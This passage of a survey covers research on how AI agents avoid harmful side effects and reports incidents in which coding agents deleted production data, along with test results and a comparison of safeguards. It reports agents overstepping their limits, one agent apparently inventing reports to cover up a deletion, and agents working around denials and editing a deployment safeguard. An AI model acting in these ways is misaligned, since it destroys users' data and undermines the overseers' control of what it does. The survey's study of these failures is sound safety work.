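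A weight of 800 would stop the softbot from deleting the measurements, but also from compressing them, since compression has an impact of 0.10 and doing nothing has none. Weld and Etzioni could rank safety above the task because their constraints covered only particular conditions and left the agent free to change everything else. Strictly ranking general impact above the task works only if useful actions score zero. Nayebi's auxiliary goals can be quite narrow, such as keeping the off switch working or preserving the power supply, and neither compressing nor deleting a file would affect those two.

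Nayebi proved that the design meets the formal requirements for corrigibility in a one-round game between an agent and a person who can switch it off. If the agent learns the scores imperfectly, the proof gives an upper bound on the probability of a violation, which grows with the errors. A multi-round version requires any program the agent starts to inherit the five scores, so that the agent can't pass harmful work to a program without them. Nayebi left open how to set the gaps between the weights automatically and how to extend the impact score to tasks with very many possible actions, such as writing code.

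## Finding out which side effects people mind

Hand-written constraints protect only what somebody thought to list, and a general impact penalty also counts changes that nobody minds. An agent could instead find out which changes people care about. In slides that the Future of Life Institute (2019) published, Krakovna asked whether measuring side effects is useful at all if agents can learn to avoid them with people in the loop. Researchers have tried asking users, inferring preferences from the state of the world, and learning from feedback. The main studies date from 2018 to 2023 and used small simulated worlds, so they are better evidence about the methods than about the agents people use now.

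### Asking permission

*Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2018) describes an agent that asks before it changes things. The agent sorts the features of its world, such as whether a carpet is clean, into free (it may change them), locked (it may not) and unknown. It treats every unknown feature as locked until the user says otherwise. A locked feature must keep its initial value in every state, so the rule works like `hands-off`.

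These rules may leave the agent with a slow plan when the user would have allowed a quicker one. Asking about every unknown feature would be "unbearably tedious", so the planner first works out which answers could matter:

1. It finds the best plan on the assumption that every unknown feature is free, and lists the unknown features that this plan changes.
2. It locks the listed features, in different combinations, and finds the best plan for each combination.
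3. If one of these plans changes an unknown feature that isn't on the list, it adds the feature and repeats step 2.
4. It stops when no combination adds anything.

A feature missing from the final list is never worth a question, because no set of answers would make the best plan change it.

Suppose a softbot has to free 30 gigabytes of disk space, and the user has not said whether it may change or delete ten of the files. It is allowed to compress some old logs, which would take 60 minutes. Deleting `old-disk.img` would take 1 minute, and compressing `results.dat` would take 20. The other eight files are videos, and any plan that involves shrinking one would take at least 90 minutes.

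With nothing locked, the best plan deletes the disk image. With the image locked, the best plan compresses `results.dat`. With both locked, the best plan compresses the logs, which needs no permission, so the list is complete. The softbot could change ten files but needs to ask about only two. The planner found those two by solving three planning problems instead of one for each of the 1,024 possible sets of permissions.

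If the softbot may ask about only one file, it needs a rule for choosing. Zhang and colleagues compare questions by their regret:

> regret of question Q = the largest possible value of u(Q′) − u(Q)

Here u(Q) is the value of the best plan the agent may carry out after hearing the answer to Q. The maximum is over every alternative question Q′ and everything the user might allow. The agent asks the question with the smallest regret. The table shows how many minutes the softbot would need.

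| What the user would allow | After asking about the image | After asking about `results.dat` |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 60 | 60 |
| Deleting the image | 1 | 60 |
| Compressing `results.dat` | 60 | 20 |
| Both | 1 | 20 |

Asking about the image loses at most 40 minutes compared with asking about `results.dat` (third row), while asking about `results.dat` could lose 59 (second row), so the softbot asks about the image. This rule doesn't require estimates of how likely each answer is.

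The researchers tested this in a simulated office with ten carpets that the robot might be allowed to dirty, across 1,500 random layouts. Their algorithm always found a question with the smallest regret, and was faster than trying every possible question. A simpler method that built up the question one step at a time often did as well for very short or very long questions. The gap between the two methods was widest when the robot could ask about four carpets and all ten were relevant.

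Every layout included a path that avoided the carpets, so the robot always had a safe plan to improve on. *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2020) drops this assumption. The agent has to find a safe plan, or prove that none exists, with as few questions as possible on average. It needs an estimate of how likely the user is to allow each change.

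Suppose a softbot has two plans for freeing space. Both require restarting the file server, after which one deletes the disk image and the other deletes the videos. The user will allow the restart with probability 0.5 and each deletion with probability 0.6. Asking about the restart first takes 1.7 questions on average, compared with 2.24 for asking about a deletion first. The restart is the better first question, even though the user is more likely to allow a deletion, because refusing the restart rules out both plans.

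With 14 carpets, finding the best order exactly took about 41 seconds per question. The researchers' two approximate methods were much faster and came close to the best possible number of questions.

Both studies assume that the user understands the features and that permission to change one doesn't imply anything about permission to change another. On a disk with thousands of files, asking about each one separately would be wasteful, and the 2018 paper suggests grouping features that the user is sure to treat alike. It also considers features that the agent may change as long as it changes them back, which is close to what `restore` allows. In one test, the robot did better to ask about a carpet than to ask whether it could leave a door open, because closing the door took only one extra step.

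### What an intact vase shows

A robot may be able to infer some of the side effects people mind from the state of a room. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) pointed out that people have usually been living in a place before a robot arrives. If an intact vase stands in the middle of a busy room, the residents have probably been walking around it, which suggests that they want it whole.

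To turn this into a calculation, they assume that a resident, Alice, has been acting on preferences that the robot can't see. Let θ be the weights she gives to features such as broken vases, and s₀ the state in which the robot finds the room. Then

> p(s₀ | θ) = the sum of p(τ | θ) over every history τ that ends in s₀

The robot considers everything Alice could have done that left the room in its present state, and looks for the weights that make that state most likely. Shah and colleagues assume that she usually picks the better action and makes fewer mistakes when more is at stake.

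An intact vase can be strong evidence that Alice cares about it. As a simplified case, suppose walking through the vase saves her effort worth 1 point each time she crosses the room, and she chooses a route with probability proportional to e raised to its reward. If she doesn't care about the vase, she goes around it 27% of the time, and the chance that it survives ten crossings is about 2 in a million. If she would lose 3 points by breaking it, she goes around it 88% of the time, and the chance that it survives ten crossings is 28%.

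The robot adds the inferred preferences to its task reward, using a weight to balance the two. Shah and colleagues compared this method with two penalties in a set of gridworlds, where they told the robot where Alice had started.

| Test | Task reward only | Penalty for changed features | Relative reachability | Inferred preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vase on the way to a door | fail | pass | pass | pass |
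| Vase and a moving toy train | fail | fail | pass | pass |
| Apples to pick, with no task reward | fail | fail | fail | pass |
| Train needs a battery, and the reward mentions the train | pass | pass if the weight is small | pass if the weight is small | pass |
| Train needs a battery, and the reward omits the train | fail | fail | fail | pass |
| Vase far from Alice's route | fail | pass | pass | fail |

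In the second test, the robot with the simple penalty broke the train immediately, because a broken train stays where it is. The battery tests show a limit of penalizing change. One of the two batteries was gone and the train was running, so the robot inferred that Alice wanted the train to run and didn't mind using up batteries, but both penalties treated taking a battery as damage.

The important failure came in the last test. Alice's route never went near the vase, so it would have been intact whether or not she cared about it. The robot learned nothing about her preference and walked through the vase. In a version where the robot was unsure where Alice had started, it also considered routes on which she would have had to avoid the vase, and it left the vase alone. But this helps only if Alice had a reason to touch the vase in some plausible history. A file in a directory that nobody has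 opened for years may be precious or worthless, and its survival is weak evidence either way.

The robot also has to guess how long Alice has been active. It learns little if its guess is too short. If its guess is too long, it still learns what to leave alone, but it concludes that she can't care much about apples, since she has picked only two. Shah and colleagues doubted that a robot should act on inferred tasks, because it might do them instead of the task Alice set. They also noted that this method would not discover some preferences, such as wanting oxygen in the air, because nobody put it there.

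The method required a complete model of the world and a hand-written list of features. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) replaced the sum over all histories with neural networks that simulate backwards from the present state. The program learned from a single snapshot of a simulated cheetah balancing on one leg to balance in much the same way, though it sometimes fell over. For running, a simpler program that tried to stay close to the observed state often earned more reward. These larger tests concerned movement, not side effects.

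The researchers acknowledged that a room may be messy because its owner is too busy to clean it. They also assumed that one person had shaped the environment. On a shared disk, a file may have survived only because the person who wanted to delete it lacked permission.

### Corrections after deployment

People discover some side effects only after a system is in use. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems*, a 2021 survey by Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, cites a robot vacuum cleaner in South Korea that caught the hair of a woman sleeping on the floor. The problem emerged only after people in Asia began using the machines.

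*Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World* (Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein, 2022) studies agents that start with no information about their side effects. In its example, a robot pushes a box across a room as fast as it can and dirties a rug because its model of the task doesn't include the rug. The robot collects feedback, trains a program to predict the penalty for each action in each situation, and plans again using those predictions. The paper compares five sources of feedback.

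| Feedback | What the person does | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Exact penalties | Says how bad an action is in a randomly chosen situation | Exact numbers are hard to give |
| Approval | Accepts or rejects an action in a randomly chosen situation | An isolated action is hard to judge, and a rejection doesn't show how bad it is |
| Correction | Watches the robot, stops it and names a better action | Somebody has to watch all the time |
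| Demonstration | Does the task a few times | The robot learns nothing about situations that didn't come up |
| Exploration | Nothing during learning | The robot may do harm, unless it practices in a simulator |

The researchers tested these kinds of feedback on box pushing and on a simulated car that splashes pedestrians when it drives fast through puddles. Programs supplied the feedback. Corrections needed the fewest samples. Exact penalties and strict approval, which rejects every harmful action, reduced the damage substantially after 500 answers. Demonstrations did not reliably help, even when more were supplied. Strict approval did worse when harm was unavoidable, because the robot could not tell a mild harm from a severe one.

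All five depend on what the robot can represent. A person may approve pushing the box on one kind of floor and reject it on another. If the robot's model doesn't record the kind of floor, the robot can't work out why the answers differ.

The agent also has a limit on how far it may depart from its best plan, which the researchers call slack. The smallest slack that avoids all the harm is

> slack = the difference in value between the best plan and the best plan without any harmful action

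If deleting the disk image is harmful and compressing `results.dat` is the next best plan, the slack is 19 minutes. A user who won't wait that long can set a smaller slack and accept the loss. In the researchers' tests, the slack was typically within 15% of the cost of the task. When every plan does some harm, no finite slack is enough, and the user has to choose a value.

This puts the task above avoiding side effects, as Weld and Etzioni did for `restore`. That is reasonable when the side effect is dirtying a rug, but not when it is destroying the only copy of a manuscript, and the researchers restricted the approach to harms that are undesirable but not critical to safety. Zhang and colleagues' agent instead puts the user's limits first and stops if it can't find a plan the user allows.

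Saisubramanian and colleagues also considered letting the person change the surroundings. The agent shows some examples of what it plans to do, and the person makes whichever small change prevents the most damage for the effort it takes, such as removing the rug. If the task is to free up disk space, the user might first move the manuscript elsewhere. The agent doesn't have to learn anything, but the person has to foresee the damage from the examples.

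### Harm that builds up

People may tolerate one splash from a puddle but not twenty. Srivastava, Saisubramanian and colleagues studied such side effects in *Planning and Learning for Non-markovian Negative Side Effects Using Finite State Controllers* (2023). "Non-Markovian" means the harm depends on the history of the plan as well as the current state and action. In their version of the box problem, dirtying up to a quarter of the rug is a mild harm and dirtying more is a severe one.

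Neither `dont-disturb` nor a penalty on single actions expresses this well. A `dont-disturb` constraint on clean patches of rug would forbid dirtying even one patch. A fixed penalty per patch is the same for the first patch as for the one that turns a mild harm into a severe one.

The planner has a memory with a handful of possible settings, called nodes. As the agent acts, the memory moves between nodes according to what has happened, and at the end it classifies the whole run as harmless, mild or severe. A learning algorithm worked out the moves from labeled runs. With eight nodes and 75 training runs, the memory classified 91% of new box-pushing runs correctly. For the car task, it took 300 training runs and seven nodes to reach 89%.

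The planner then looks for the best plan that keeps predicted harm below a limit and stays within the slack. In the box problem, the original plan did severe harm in 95% of simulated runs. The new planner found no solution with a slack of 15%, but with 20% it found one that caused no harm. For the car, 15% was enough.

Saisubramanian and colleagues' earlier method failed on these tests even with a perfect model of the immediate harms. One reason was that it couldn't represent the history. The other was that it limited the loss at each step to (1 − γ) times the total slack. In a small example, the robot could protect the rug by wrapping the box, at a loss of 5, which was exactly the slack. With γ at 0.99, the earlier method allowed a loss of only 0.05 per step, so the robot could never wrap the box. The new planner can use all the slack in one step.

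### How many questions people will answer

Weld and Etzioni guessed that vigilance would annoy people, but they were considering an agent that watches what others do. Users may be more willing to answer questions about the agent's own plan, since they want the result. None of these experiments measured how many questions people will tolerate, and Zhang and colleagues' description "unbearably tedious" is also an assumption.

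The methods differ greatly in how much input they need from people. In the file-server example, the agent asks fewer than two questions on average. Five hundred approvals are far more than most people would give for one chore, though a maker could collect them once and reuse them for many customers. Reuse works for harms that most people agree on, but not for one person's preferences about their own files. Labeled runs have the further drawback that some of them must contain the harm.

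Inference takes none of the user's time, and it could make the questions better. The 2020 method needs the probability that the user will allow each change, and the state of the disk is some evidence of that. If `paper.tex` has survived years of clearing out, the user probably won't let the softbot delete it, so the softbot shouldn't ask first about a plan that depends on deleting it. Shah and colleagues similarly suggested that a robot could tell Alice when her instructions conflict with what it has inferred and ask her what she wants. Questions are most useful where inference fails, as with the vase that Alice never walked past. Coding agents already ask users such questions through permission prompts, but usually about one action at a time, whereas Zhang and colleagues' agent compares whole plans before it asks.

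## Software agents built on language models

Coding agents built on language models now do the work that Etzioni's group had planned for its softbots. They search directories, edit files, run commands and call outside services. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a benchmark of how these agents overstep, reports that they have millions of users. People give them requests in ordinary language, and nobody has to encode the preconditions and effects of each command. The agents can therefore do far more than Rodney could, but they also have no list of effects to check against a constraint. The deleted manuscript was a thought experiment in 1994, but agents have since destroyed real data.

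### Data that agents have destroyed

In July 2025 the investor Jason Lemkin was building a web application with an agent from Replit, whose service writes and runs software from a user's descriptions. According to a press article reposted as *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, Lemkin worked with the agent for nine days on a front end for a database of business contacts, then told it to freeze the code. Nolan (2025) reported in *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company's database* that the agent deleted the live database during the freeze.

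Lemkin's instructions had ruled out deleting the production database, though they didn't mention it. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) reports an instruction not to change any code without permission. SFist's *Local Company's AI Agent Panics, Deletes Production Data, Then Hallucinates a Cover-Up* (2025) reports an instruction to show all proposed changes before making them, which covers the database even if the first instruction applies only to code. Lemkin also said that the agent invented reports and user data and declared the loss permanent, but Replit recovered the records.

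On April 24, 2026, the programming agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the customer database of PocketOS, a company that makes software for car rental firms. Techzine's *AI agent deleted production environment after acting autonomously* reports that the agent was working in a staging environment, a separate copy of a system for testing, when it ran into a problem with a login credential. It tried to fix this itself, using a token that was meant for a narrow purpose but gave broad access to the company's cloud provider. One call deleted a storage volume that held both the data and the backups. The most recent usable restore point was months old.

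Nobody had asked for a deletion, and the agent's instructions prohibited destructive commands in Git, a program that records the history of a project's files, unless the user requested them. Business Today's *It took 9 seconds* (2026) prints the statement the agent wrote when the company's engineers confronted it. The agent quoted this rule, conceded that deleting a database was far worse than anything the rule named, and wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment. This account fits the events, though a language model's explanation of its own past behavior may be only a plausible story.

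A `dont-disturb` constraint on "the record is in the database or in a backup" would have forbidden the call, because the call left the record in neither place. But, as with reformatting a tape, Weld and Etzioni's planner would have detected the violation only if the call's description had listed the loss of the backups as an effect.

In July 2026 several developers reported losing data while using Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, with the model GPT-5.6 Sol. *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data* (Ticong, 2026) describes three of these reports. Joey Kudish said that the agent finished its task, then began a cleanup nobody had requested and deleted files from the home directory because of a wrong path. Bruno Lemos's agent ran tests that emptied the tables of a live database. Matt Shumer lost almost all the files on a Mac. None of these accounts mentions an instruction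 against the deletion, and few people would think to write one.

Thibault Sottiaux, who leads the Codex team, explained that the losses occurred most often when users had given the agent full access to the computer and turned off its protections (quoted in Willison, 2026). In UNIX-like systems, `$HOME` holds the path of the user's home directory. He said the model tried to point `$HOME` to a temporary directory and then deleted the real home directory by mistake. This could happen, for example, if the new value applied to only one command and a later command deleted whatever `$HOME` referred to. The plan would have been harmless if `$HOME` had referred to the temporary directory.

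OpenAI had seen another mix-up over names in its own testing. A user approved the deletion of three named virtual machines, which are simulated computers that run on a larger one. Codex couldn't find them, so it picked three others without asking, stopped what was running on them and deleted their workspaces, which may have contained unsaved work. It kept the goal of deleting three machines but dropped the requirement that they be the ones the user had named, whereas Rodney might have renamed a manuscript to make it fit the description `core-dump`.

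### Testing for destructive actions

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) warns that simple requests such as "clean the folder" can lead to commands that lose data. OpenAI trained the model not to revert a simulated user's edits and added a prompt telling the agent to ask about conflicting edits. To measure the effect, it built a test of whether a model preserves the user's changes and avoids destructive actions. GPT-5.2-Codex scored 0.76 and GPT-5.3-Codex scored 0.88. GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 0.86, according to the *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026).

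Training with a simulated user protects work that `dont-disturb` doesn't cover, such as a paragraph that the user adds an hour into the task.

In a harder test, the agent has to undo its own work after a long session in which the user has been making changes too, so it must remember who changed what. This is close to what Weld and Etzioni wanted from `restore`, which was not meant to make an agent undo changes made by others. OpenAI reports two scores for each model.

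| Model | Undid its own changes perfectly | Kept the user's work |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 0.18 | 0.53 |

GPT-5.3-Codex did best on the simpler test and worst on this one, so a model that has learned not to overwrite a user's edits may still lose them when asked to revert something. Even GPT-5.4 Thinking, which OpenAI had trained for this, lost some of the user's work about half the time.

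Up to GPT-5.5, OpenAI relied on extra cautionary prompts to keep these scores high. It trained GPT-5.6 to do without them so that the model could work more independently. In a test where the researchers planted user changes and data in the agent's way, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.83 for not overwriting them, compared with 0.88 for GPT-5.5, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). When the models also had to finish the task correctly, both scored 0.44. The smaller GPT-5.6 Luna scored 0.73 and 0.32 on the two measures.

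OpenAI also estimates how often such behavior would occur in ordinary use by having the new model regenerate the last turn of past conversations and classifying the results. *The Agentic Blast Radius* (Vaughan, 2026) gives the estimated rates of destructive behavior from a preview of the GPT-5.6 card, which were 0.019% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.003% for GPT-5.5. Both rates are low, but with millions of users even the lower one means that some people will lose files. OpenAI attributed the behavior to the model's assumption that an action was allowed unless somebody had explicitly and unambiguously prohibited it, an assumption that classical planners also make.

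The next generation did better. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports tests of the company's models in simulated workplaces with e-mail, web browsers and project software. Ambiguous instructions, similar-looking resources and complicated permissions made mistakes easy, but every task had a safe solution. Each model worked with and without a confirmation policy, a text telling it when to stop and ask the user. The table shows how often four kinds of outcome occurred.

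| Outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol, no policy | GPT-5.6 Sol, with policy | GPT-6 Astra, no policy | GPT-6 Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Destructive action | 2.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Unauthorized transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Unauthorized message to outsiders | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| Data sent where it should not go | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |

Deletion was the rarest of the four. An agent can spend the user's money or disclose a customer list while leaving every file intact, and the policy did not reduce Astra's disclosures.

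On 54,218 past tasks from OpenAI staff, 34 of Astra's runs were flagged for serious misbehavior, such as deleting cloud data without approval, compared with 73 of GPT-5.6 Sol's. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of runs, compared with 2.8% for Sol, and this awareness may have improved its behavior. But when OpenAI excluded the tasks where either model showed such awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags.

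Results on independent benchmarks are much worse than OpenAI's figures. *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026) uses harmless coding tasks that an agent can complete while still causing damage, and checks for both with programs. Frontier agents completed over 95.1% of the tasks on average, but only 37.0% without causing harm. These results differ from OpenAI's mostly because of how the tasks were selected. The benchmark shows how agents behave when a task contains a trap, while past traffic shows how often traps occur. Neither measures a particular user's risk of losing a file, which depends on what the agent can access.

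*SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* covers about 7,400 cases of agents overstepping in code edits, file operations and system commands. Giving agents written guidelines and purpose-built tools cut misbehavior by up to 52% without making them worse at their tasks.

### One deletion under six kinds of protection

Suppose an agent is freeing space in a project directory and is about to run `rm paper.tex`. Developers can add several kinds of safeguards. The table shows what each one does, depending on which of the project's files have copies elsewhere.

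| Protection | Only `paper.tex` has no copy | Every file has a copy | Only `notes.txt` has no copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction: "never delete files without asking" | model should ask | model should ask | model should ask |
| Permission prompt for `rm` | user decides | user decides | user decides |
| Deny list containing `rm` | blocked | blocked | blocked |
| Sandbox around the project | runs | runs | runs |
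| Rule: every file must have a copy before anything is deleted | blocked | runs | blocked |
| Rule: no file may lose its last copy | blocked | runs | runs |

The first three protections restrict kinds of action, whatever their consequences. The sandbox also ignores consequences, but it restricts actions by location. The fifth protection requires a state to hold, so a missing copy of `notes.txt` blocks even unrelated deletions. The last is the 1994 backup constraint, which forbids only new violations.

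Instructions are rules that the user or developer writes into the text the model reads along with its task. The model takes them into account when it chooses a command, but no other program checks its choice. Plain language can express all three kinds of rule, including "don't delete the last copy of anything". The confirmation policy shows that instructions can work well, and so does a test in which the UK AI Security Institute gave Astra difficult hacking exercises in a simulated network. When the instructions did not mention internet access, Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs. When they excluded it more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500. But Lemkin's agent also had clear instructions and violated them.

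**Permission prompts.** The program that runs the model's commands shows the user a command and waits for approval before running it. Under a confirmation policy, by contrast, the model has to notice that it should ask. The prompt always appears, but the user has to know whether a copy of the manuscript exists. If a command fails inside Codex's sandbox, Codex can ask the user to approve running it with full access to the computer.

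**Allow and deny lists.** The program refuses commands on a deny list, or runs only those on an allow list. Codex lets users keep such lists of websites for each project. An agent can easily get around a deny list for deletions by accident. Blocking `rm` doesn't block `git clean -xfd`, which deletes every file that Git isn't tracking, or a short script that removes files. An allow list has fewer gaps but stops more useful work.

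A sandbox uses the operating system to confine the agent, whatever command it runs. By default, Codex can change files only in the current project and has no network access. With these settings, `rm -rf $HOME` fails, so the sandbox would have prevented the losses that Sottiaux described. It does not protect a manuscript inside the project, because the agent must be able to edit files there. Restricting file access also would not have protected PocketOS's data, which an agent with network access and a powerful token could delete from anywhere.

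A file's location can also be misleading. Windows has junctions, which are directory entries that lead to a directory somewhere else. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* reports on an agent that mishandled them.

**Checks before each action.** Codex's Auto-review feature uses a second model to judge certain commands that would run outside the sandbox. If the reviewer finds a command unsafe, it blocks the command and tells the agent not to try anything similar. Unlike a list, the reviewer can consider the circumstances. However, it doesn't examine every command inside the sandbox, so `rm paper.tex` could run unreviewed. An agent may also keep trying after a refusal. In a test that began just after a denial, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around it in 5% of runs, mostly by repeating a similar command, and GPT-6 Astra never did.

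Developers can write fixed rules instead. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026), a study of coding agents' failures, recommends requiring an agent to read a file before writing to it, and to confirm the differences for critical files. The recommendation is based on 134 cases of destructive operations and 105 in which the agent had missing or outdated information about the project. The rule restricts a kind of action, but its aim is to give the agent a correct picture of the initial state, as Golden's `initially` annotation did for softbots.

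The last row of the table is the hardest to implement. For `rm paper.tex`, a short program can look for a copy and block the command if there is none. But Lemos's agent emptied a database by running tests, and the command to run tests doesn't show which tables they will clear. A program that enforces "no record may lose its last copy" would have to predict the effects of arbitrary software or intercept the changes as they happen.

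### Training a model on PDDL3 constraints

Where a complete description of the actions does exist, a language model can learn to plan within formal constraints. Fan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SafeGen-LLM*, trained models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, small by current standards, to write plans for robots. They used four standard planning domains and added safety constraints in PDDL3 to each:

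- In Blocksworld, a robot stacks blocks and has to put a supporting block in place before the blocks it supports.
- In Ferry, a boat carries cars and must never be overloaded.
- In Grippers, robots deliver objects and may not work at the same time in a narrow room.
- In Spanner, a worker tightens nuts in a safe order, and only a limited number of people may enter the tool shed.

The researchers generated 1,000 problems per domain, solved them with a classical planner called OPTIC, and kept only the solutions that passed VAL, a program that checks plans. Half of the problems served for the first stage of training, in which the model learned to reproduce the correct plans. In the second stage, the model wrote several plans of its own for each of the other problems, and a reward based on VAL's verdict showed which were better. From worst to best, the verdicts were:

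1. VAL cannot read the plan.
2. The plan breaks a safety constraint.
3. The plan includes an action whose preconditions don't hold.
4. The plan is safe but doesn't reach the goal.
5. The plan succeeds.

Each of the middle three verdicts has its own range of rewards, and the ranges don't overlap. Within a range, the reward is

> r = r⁻ + (r⁺ − r⁻) × ρ

where r⁻ and r⁺ are the ends of the range and ρ measures progress. For a plan that breaks a constraint or a precondition, ρ is the step at which this first happens, divided by the length of the correct plan. If the correct plan has ten steps and the model's plan first breaks a constraint at the sixth, ρ is 0.6. For a safe plan that misses the goal, ρ is the fraction of the goal it achieves. A safe plan that achieves nothing therefore earns more than an unsafe plan that gets almost everything done. Weld and Etzioni ranked `dont-disturb` and the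 user's goal in the same order.

The test set had 50 new problems in each domain. These are the totals for two of the models, out of 200 plans.

| Model | Stage | Successful plans | Plans that broke a safety constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | After learning from correct plans | 174 | 8 |
| Qwen3-14B | After training with rewards | 191 | 1 |
| Llama-8B | After learning from correct plans | 144 | 13 |
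| Llama-8B | After training with rewards | 171 | 4 |

Before training, Qwen3-14B solved two problems and Llama-8B solved none. The fully trained Qwen3-14B solved 168 of the problems and broke a constraint in 8 when the researchers gave it ordinary-language versions, which it had not seen in training. A user who describes a constraint in English therefore gets less protection than one who writes it in PDDL3.

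Fan and colleagues tested the models on new problems from the four domains in the training data, although they describe the models as generalizing to new safety properties across domains. The results show that a model can learn a fixed set of constraints and apply them to unfamiliar problems, but not how it would handle a kind of constraint it had never seen. When building the problem set, they also removed every problem without a valid plan, so the models never had to refuse, and no problem began with an `always` condition already broken.

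Much larger models may not need the special training. In a separate test, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved all 96 harder problems from Blocksworld and Grippers. With a limit of five minutes per problem, OPTIC solved 53 and Fast Downward, another classical planner, solved 20.

Even one violation in 200 plans is too many if the robot is lifting something heavy. Fan and colleagues connected their model to SafePilot, a program that checks each plan and requests a new one if it finds an error. Success rose from 95.5% to 97.5%, with an average of 1.16 attempts per problem. The model generates plans quickly, and if the robot carries out only those that pass the check, it never breaks a constraint, provided that the action descriptions are correct.

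### Guessing what people want left alone

A coding agent has no such checker, because nobody can list the effects of every program it might run or write. Developers therefore publish rates of destructive behavior instead of a proof like Weld and Etzioni's.

The softbots Rodney and the UNIX Consultant depended on what somebody had written down for them, whereas agents built on language models have learned from human writing and from training that people generally want their data kept. In OpenAI's simulated workplaces, which were designed to make mistakes easy, even GPT-5.6 Sol with no confirmation policy took a destructive action in only 2.9% of cases.

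An agent may recognize a limit and still put the task first. In one simulated run, a user asked GPT-6 Astra to deploy emergency changes from code that nobody had reviewed. A safeguard allowed deployment only from the main version of the code, so Astra edited the deployment script to make an exception and tried again. Weld and Etzioni's agent would have refused to do this. In another of OpenAI's tests, agents ran into barriers such as a message denying them access, and GPT-5.6 Sol looked for a way around the barrier in 64% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 19%.
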